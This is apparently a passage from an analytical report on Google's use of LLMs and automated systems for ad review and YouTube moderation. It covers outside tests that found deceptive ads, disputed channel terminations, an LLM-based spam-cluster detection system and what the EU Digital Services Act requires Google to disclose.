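Two narrower results come closer to measuring what users experience. After scammers began posing as airline customer service, Google added protections and reported that scam attacks on airline-related searches fell by more than 80%. It also reported that new protections in 2024 reduced scams impersonating official sites, such as visa services, by more than 70%. Google gives no method for either figure and doesn't say whether these protections used LLMs.

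### YouTube and the 2025 risk assessment

YouTube has said less. In a November 2023 post, *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*, YouTube said generative AI was helping it quickly expand the information it uses to train its classifiers, so that it could catch new kinds of abuse sooner. Richardson later described a similar use of LLMs to generate training examples. YouTube did not name the generative model or give a figure for the improvement.

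Google's 2025 systemic risk assessment does not fill this gap. Google must produce one each year under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that requires large platforms to assess the risks they create and report on their moderation. The 2025 assessment covers July 2024 to June 2025 and includes Search and YouTube. In a section on the company as a whole, Google repeated that LLMs let it build abuse detectors faster. It added that it was still testing the techniques and that "deployment remains at an early stage".

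The phrase "early stage" seems inconsistent with the 50 LLM enhancements that Google had reported for ads in 2024. Ads may have been ahead of other products. Google may also have reused old wording, since the passage on financial scams closely follows the one Lennox published in March 2024, and the statement about testing resembles Storey's speech of October 2023. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of how widely Google was using LLMs by mid-2025.

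According to newer information in the assessment, Google had begun using Gemini to help moderate content across languages, which increased the range of violations its automated systems could recognize. Google's example is a Gemini-based system that looks for spam and profane slang in user reviews on Google Play, its app store. For every service it assessed, including Search and YouTube, Google found some remaining risk that automated systems would perform worse in some languages and dialects.

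In describing YouTube enforcement, Google refers to machine learning and automated systems but doesn't name an LLM. Automated systems first detected over 96% of the videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 95% in the second quarter of 2024. YouTube removed about 55% of violating videos before anyone watched them and another 27% after one to ten views. Like the 99% figure for ads, these percentages exclude violations that Google never found.

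The Violative View Rate avoids that problem because it also covers videos that YouTube has left up. YouTube puts the rate at around 0.1% of views. Arnold Barnett, a statistics professor at MIT, reviewed the method in 2021 and judged it sound. The rate can rise temporarily after YouTube tightens a policy, because videos that were previously allowed then count as violations. It reflects the combined effect of classifiers, human reviewers and user reports, so it cannot show what an LLM contributed.

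## What outside tests, complaints and legal disclosures show

Google's statistics leave out violating ads that its systems never found. Outsiders can look for some of them in the Ads Transparency Center, Google's public archive, which includes ads that passed review and ran. In 2026, researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands announced that they had searched the archive for deceptive software ads using AdLens, a tool they built.

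### Deceptive ads in Google's archive

Antipov (2026) reported in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, for the Russian site SecurityLab, that the team collected 188,834 ads for programs, phone utilities and computer equipment. After the team removed duplicate ads with identical text, 112,761 remained. EmbeddingGemma, a Google model, ranked these by their similarity to known scam patterns. Two LLMs, Google's Gemma 3 and the Chinese model Qwen 3.5, then judged the suspicious ads independently, and Gemma 4 settled their disagreements. The Gemma models are separate from Gemini and are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

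| Type of ad | Unique ads found | Impressions in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Scareware, which frightens users with invented threats | 238 | Over 16 million |
| False promises | 3,346 | About 89.9 million |
| Ads that hide their purpose or who placed them | 258 | 1.6 million for one French ad |

One scareware ad told users that 33 types of viruses had damaged their phone, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. Ads in the second group promised to recover photos deleted years ago or to locate anyone from a phone number. The group's most viewed ad had been running for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions, about 16% of the group's total.

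The researchers reported more than 20 of the ads to Google from an account in the EU, where users receive updates on their reports. Google decided that most of the ads broke no rules. It agreed that others broke rules, but some of those were still visible a week later. Google said it couldn't review one scareware ad that was publicly visible in the archive and still collecting impressions.

The team also found 42 ads leading to a domain associated with TamperedChef, a campaign that used fake PDF programs to spread data-stealing software. Several security services had already flagged the domain. When the researchers reported one of the ads, Google removed it, but the other 41 kept running. Google apparently didn't extend its correct decision to other ads with the same destination, whereas its 2024 image pipeline copied verdicts to near-duplicate pictures, at the risk of spreading a mistake.

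Ritik Roongta, one of the NYU researchers, told Help Net Security that the researchers had tried to contact Google's Trust & Safety team about blocking such ads in bulk but received no response. Roongta acknowledged that scammers often change domains, so a blocklist would need constant updating.

At least some of these ads are clear misses, because Google agreed that they broke its rules or they led to a known malicious domain. The rest are less certain. Google may have reviewed the ads badly when it rejected most of the reports, or AdLens's definition of deception may be broader than the one in Google's policies.

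The findings do not give an overall miss rate, meaning the share of all violating ads submitted by advertisers that Google failed to catch. AdLens flagged 3,842 ads, or 3.4% of the unique ads it examined, but the archive excludes ads that Google blocked before they ran. The miss rate would be about 1% if Google had blocked another 380,000 ads of the same kinds, and 50% if it had blocked only 3,842. AdLens covered only software ads shown in the European Economic Area. Antipov notes that it works less well on ads without text and cannot read Cyrillic or Arabic script in images, so it probably missed some deceptive ads.

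The findings also don't refute Google's claim to have stopped over 99% of bad ads early. That figure covers only ads that Google blocked or removed, so it could be accurate however many other bad ads AdLens found. Antipov suggests, correctly, that the small remaining percentage can still produce millions of impressions.

The LLM stage took less than 12 hours on a processor that cost $1.57 an hour, or under $19. Inexpensive models can evidently find ads that Google's review missed, at least when they can run for hours and check for only a few kinds of deception. Google has to review all kinds of ads, often within milliseconds, without blocking too many honest advertisers.

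Chris Greening, who publishes electronics projects and videos, ran a much smaller test with Gemini. *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (atomic14, 2026) describes an ad in the YouTube app that imitated an iPhone's "storage full" alert, with fake "Yes" and "No" buttons. Greening reported the ad twice, and Google replied both times that the ad didn't break the rules. Gemini called it misrepresentation and recommended disapproving it. Greening blamed human reviewers, but Google's replies don't show whether a person or a model had checked the ad.

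This single case shows that Gemini could recognise a deceptive ad that Google's review had let through. It doesn't show how often Gemini would enforce policies wrongly at scale, because Greening picked an ad that already looked deceptive, and a model that rejected every ad would have passed the same test. To measure that, someone would have to run Gemini on thousands of ads, most of them legitimate, and count the mistakes.

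### The YouTube terminations of 2025

YouTube creators have complained mainly about wrongful enforcement. *YouTube responds to mass channel bans and moderation concerns* (Bennett, 2025) reports that the technology YouTuber Enderman raised the alarm about the loss of several channels at the start of November 2025. Enderman, whose main channel had 350,000 subscribers, blamed an automated system for linking it to an unrelated banned account. YouTube later restored the channel.

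On 9 December YouTube terminated SplashPlate, a Pokémon channel, on the grounds that it had evaded an earlier ban. Another channel had copied one of SplashPlate's videos, including the watermark, and YouTube apparently mistook the original for the copy. TeamYouTube, the company's support account, called the decision final. YouTube reversed the termination the next day, after the case had drawn wide attention, PPC Land reported.

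That same day, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, defended AI moderation in an interview with *Time*, which had named him CEO of the Year. Mohan said the technology was improving "literally every week" and made enforcement more precise and better able to handle YouTube's scale. The YouTuber MoistCr1TiKaL called this "delusional" and argued that AI should only flag channels for a person to judge. YouTube says its systems already do this except in high-confidence cases. Mohan's remarks, as quoted by PPC Land, include no error rate.

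The number of terminations added to the anger. Esports News UK reported in *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* that on 11 December TeamYouTube confirmed it had terminated over 12 million channels that year and blamed a scam operation in Southeast Asia for a spike. Clownfish TV, a commentary outlet critical of YouTube, puts more than 7 million of them in the third quarter. Because YouTube publishes its enforcement figures by quarter and the fourth quarter wasn't over, the 12 million probably covers January to September, so the full-year total would be higher.

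Most of the 12 million channels that YouTube terminated probably didn't belong to established creators. Only about 3 million channels earn money through YouTube's Partner Program, and spammers can open channels in bulk. The animator Nani Josh, who had also lost a channel, questioned whether 12 million creators had all broken the rules.

Trends in the reasons for termination are also hard to follow. In its figures from April to June 2025 onward, YouTube moved some terminations for deceptive practices from "Misinformation" to its spam category, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Part of any rise in spam terminations at that point would come from this change.

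### Appeals rejected within minutes

Nani Josh's channel had 650,000 subscribers when YouTube terminated it for "spam and scam" on 13 November. Josh said every video was original and that YouTube rejected the appeal in five minutes. Other creators reported rejections within minutes, although one had been waiting for an answer since 1 October. TeamYouTube told that creator on 8 November that people review appeals, which takes time.

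PPC Land reported that any appeal after the first triggers a standard email referring the creator to the original decision. This may explain some of the instant replies, but it would not explain an instant rejection of a first appeal.

YouTube has also admitted using AI to help process appeals, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). This could mean software sorts the appeals or drafts replies while a person still decides. A reviewer might need only a few minutes to recognise an obvious spam channel. A five-minute rejection of a channel with a large library of original animation is harder to explain, but the timing alone doesn't prove that nobody looked at it.

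YouTube responded to the complaints on 13 November. Its support and Trust & Safety teams had spent a week checking hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them. They upheld most of the terminations and found no bugs. YouTube said the channels it refused to restore had done things like upload large numbers of auto-generated videos or copy other people's videos with minimal edits.

In this review, YouTube checked its own decisions and covered only people who had complained publicly, so the results provide little evidence about the millions of other terminations. The review also came before the SplashPlate case. YouTube denied that automation had decided the best-known cases, but an automated system could still have flagged a channel before a person approved the termination.

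Creator Handbook reported that YouTube provided no data on how many channel terminations it overturns. YouTube does publish figures on appeals against video removals, and Google's *Transparency Report* says those appeals go to human review. Similar figures for channel terminations would at least show how often YouTube admits a mistake.

No published source ties the disputed terminations to an LLM. Creators and YouTube both refer only to "AI" or "automation". Enderman's complaint was about a link between accounts, and software can link accounts by shared devices or internet addresses without analyzing any content.

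### A Google system that uses an LLM to terminate channels

Google engineers have described a system in which an LLM helps decide whether to terminate channels. It targets groups of accounts that mass-produce AI-generated spam. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports, in one version of its abstract, that the system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months at "a major Online Video Platform". Outlook Respawn reported in July 2026 that Google had not confirmed that the platform was YouTube.

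The full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system in which one classifier uses technical signals and behaviour patterns to look for accounts that the same person or script probably controls. Another part of the system condenses each channel's video frames, audio, transcripts and upload pace into a short text, which an LLM reads to score the channel. The engineers name Gemini 2.0 Flash as an example of a suitable model and adapt it with Low-Rank Adaptation, which trains a small number of parameters instead of the whole model. If the score is high enough, the system acts without human review. It can also approve channels automatically, and it sends ambiguous ones to people.

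The engineers tested the LLM part on several kinds of AI-generated content:

| Content | Automated decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violates | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approved | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violates | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approved | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore, a child safety category | Approved | 72% | 95% |

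At 95% precision, one in 20 channels that the LLM marks as violating is compliant. The full system may do better, because it also requires evidence that a channel belongs to a coordinated group. The weakest result is for shock and gore, where 28% of the channels the LLM approved in the test broke the rules. These errors leave harmful videos up, and the creators have no reason to appeal.

Mathur and colleagues also report an overturn rate below 1% for the system's decisions. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* points out that 1% of 50,000 clusters would be 500, and that the rate leaves out creators who never appealed or who lost. It cites the newsletter writer Jim Louderback's concern that a legitimate media company that shares templates and synchronises uploads could look like a spam network. The clusters average only 2.6 channels each, and a creator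 who runs two or three similar channels might look like a spam network too.

It is unclear how much of this Google has put into use. The full paper presents the system as a design and attributes its results to test data, but it refers to six months of operation. A different version of the abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), describes sorting channels for review instead of terminating them. It gives a false positive rate below 0.05% on a test set of 16,250 candidate channels a week, which would mean at most eight wrongly flagged a week. One abstract estimates that the system saves about 83 hours of labour, and the other estimates over 1,100 hours a week.

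Even if the platform is YouTube, 130,000 terminations would be only about 1% of the 12 million, and nothing published connects the system to Enderman, SplashPlate or Nani Josh. The evidence still makes it plausible that an LLM has contributed to some channel terminations.

*The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes another tool built by Google engineers, which uses several LLM-based agents to investigate suspicious groups of channels. One agent studies the links between channels, another their behaviour and a third their content, and a "root agent" then gives a verdict. The content agent also looks for videos that break the "spirit" of a policy without clearly breaking its wording. That could help catch spammers who stay just inside the rules, but creators would find such decisions harder to predict or contest. The engineers plan to measure how often the tool agrees with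 human analysts, but the paper gives no results.

YouTube acted more visibly against AI-generated content in early 2026. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* (2026) counted 16 large channels, with a combined 35 million subscribers, that had disappeared or lost videos, mostly around January. In a January letter, Mohan said YouTube was building on its existing systems against spam and clickbait. Neither the count nor the part of the letter quoted by Fstoppers links the removals to an LLM.

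### What European law requires Google to disclose

The Digital Services Act lets European users challenge these decisions. A platform must tell users whether it used automation in a decision against them, and it may not decide their complaints by automated means alone. YouTube would break the rule on complaints if it rejected a European creator's appeal without any human involvement.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* relays the account of one user who did, the owner of an electric vehicle channel called Chase Car. According to the owner, an automated system stopped the channel from earning money, a human reviewer cleared the channel, and YouTube terminated it for spam months later. The dispute body found that the termination "was not rightful", but YouTube had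 not acted on the finding by the owner's latest update. The DSA requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith but doesn't make their decisions binding.

The Chase Car case doesn't establish Search Engine Journal's conclusion that an AI system can overturn a favourable human verdict. YouTube has separate rules for earning money and for staying on the site, so the reviewer may have cleared the channel under a different set of rules from the one used in the final decision. The owner's description of events also doesn't show that software made that decision.

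The DSA requires platforms to report publicly what they use automated moderation for, indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate and the safeguards they apply. The largest services must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown matters because Google expects automated systems to perform worse in some languages. The DSA doesn't prescribe how to calculate accuracy, so a company could use the share of automated decisions reversed on appeal.

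Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube for January to June 2025. YouTube processed 221,631 of 741,820 notices alleging illegal content, about 30%, without human involvement. This figure doesn't cover spam terminations or appeals against them, and it doesn't measure how often the automated processing was correct.

The report leaves out most ads that Google blocked before anyone saw them, so readers cannot use it to check the 99% claim or to count the honest advertisers Google stopped at that stage.

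The figure for legal notices doesn't separate LLMs from other software either, and the DSA doesn't require Google to separate them. The law applies to "automated means", which include keyword filters, digital fingerprints and classifiers as well as LLMs, so Google could comply fully without revealing how accurate Gemini is.

The DSA also requires yearly independent audits. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the company's response to its auditors' recommendations for June 2024 to May 2025. These include changes to its terms and conditions, handling of notices and risk assessments, but none under Article 15, which contains the basic duty to report on the accuracy of automated systems. The auditors assessed whether Google met its legal duties, and a company can meet a duty to report its error rate even if the rate is high.
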